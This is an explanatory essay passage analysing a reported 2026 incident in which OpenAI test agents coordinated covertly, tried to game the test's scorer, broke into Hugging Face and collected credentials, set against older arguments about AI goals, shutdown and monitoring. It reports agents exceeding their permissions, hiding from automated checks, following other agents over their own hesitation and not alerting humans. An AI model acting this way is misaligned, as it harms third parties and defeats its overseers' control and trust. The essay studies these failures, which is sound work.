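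OpenAI had given the agents problems from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. To solve each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the intended kind. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They soon discovered how to work out the hidden text without solving the problems.

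That would have earned full marks. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they got the text. They began looking for ways to deceive it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

They based this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system sorted the reasons each agent gave, and most agents gave more than one. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally. The primary motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to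 check these classifications carefully.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were just completing a task and may not have considered it cheating. The later investigation supports the first claim but not the second. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part, but most continued. The investigators found no agent that alerted a human.

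### What the agents' motives say about goals

The incident is a good test of Banavar's reassurance because his premise about goals largely held. People at OpenAI supplied the original goal. The agents worked towards it without supervision, as he had said such systems could, and the result was a break-in that OpenAI did not want.

The agents also took on goals from one another. In OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Banavar assumed that a machine's instructions come from a person, but an agent that reads messages can get them from anyone, including a copy of itself.

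Some of this fits Omohundro's argument closely. The agents broke into other machines and collected credentials because these might be useful later. His 2008 talk also included an example similar to their interest in the scorer. He imagined a chess robot whose goal is to raise an internal count of its wins, and pointed out that it could change the number without playing. He said designers can avoid this by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. An agent that tries to get a high test score has a goal much like the robot's.

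Omohundro predicted that machines would protect themselves, but some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with pursuing a goal, since an agent with an impossible task has little to lose. But agents also helped others when this did not advance their own tasks, which a machine with a single goal of its own would not do.

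OpenAI attributes some of these habits to training. It had trained models to work together on shared tasks, and it believes this led them to communicate where they were not supposed to. During one training run, agents also cheated in increasingly complex ways, and the training reinforced the cheating. If training is the main cause, the agents may have been repeating what had worked before, without deriving it from their goal as Russell's robot does. This matters for prevention because better training might remove a bad habit, while an incentive to cheat could return with every new task. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the causes in training, so their findings can't show which explanation is right.

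The incident is not evidence that the agents would resist a shutdown either, though the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* lists shutdown resistance among the drives that AI systems are beginning to exhibit. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. When some of the others found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, they decided to wait or told the rest that the route was closed.

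### What they say about consciousness

One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the shared messages. Language models learn from text by people who write such things when they are excited, so the exclamation doesn't show whether the agent felt anything. Nobody has a test that could settle the question.

The break-in therefore can't strictly refute Buchanan, because only a machine known to be unconscious could be a counterexample to his second premise. But the investigators' explanation doesn't rely on consciousness. An impossible task, a score to win and a possible way around the rules are enough to explain the attack. Even if the agents were unconscious, they had something that functioned as a reason to do serious harm.

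Buchanan's more specific claim, that such a machine would not rise against us, is better supported. The agents showed very little interest in people. Most of their attempts at concealment targeted automated checks, and investigators found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive humans. Hugging Face, like the child in the coffee example, was in the way of something they were trying to get. Even without hostility, this kind of behavior can cause damage that an owner has to repair.

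All of this rests on transcripts that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse, although agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and analysing them by hand in the available time was impossible. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators could not entirely rule out that the model had deceived them. They did catch it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Their reliance on it is close to the dependence Dennett described, though they were open about its faults.

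The same problem affects the "AI guardians" that Etzioni proposed in 2016 to monitor other AI systems. OpenAI had a similar program, which reads agents' reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says that the current version would have flagged the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face.

The test also differed greatly from ordinary use, because the task called for hacking and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions ChatGPT normally uses can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

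In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This was her personal impression, and there is no agreed scale for how close an attack comes to a takeover. The agents had no plan to take over anything, and the people who ran their computers could still stop them.

Campbell's forecast looks much worse after July 2026. He expected safety questions to become important in decades, but they became important in one. Etzioni had joked about self-driving cars that "it's not like 100 of them are going to get together" to take the White House. Seven hundred agents have since worked together to attack a company, while researchers were still arguing about whether any machine had reached general intelligence. The attack took only skill with computers, persistence and a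 network connection, none of which requires the full range of human abilities.

OpenAI's response has something in common with both sides of the 2016 debate. The company has isolated its test machines better and now monitors more of its agents, the kind of ordinary security work the White House recommended. It is also trying to train agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents. This work is closer to what Goodfellow and Critch wanted researchers to start on early.
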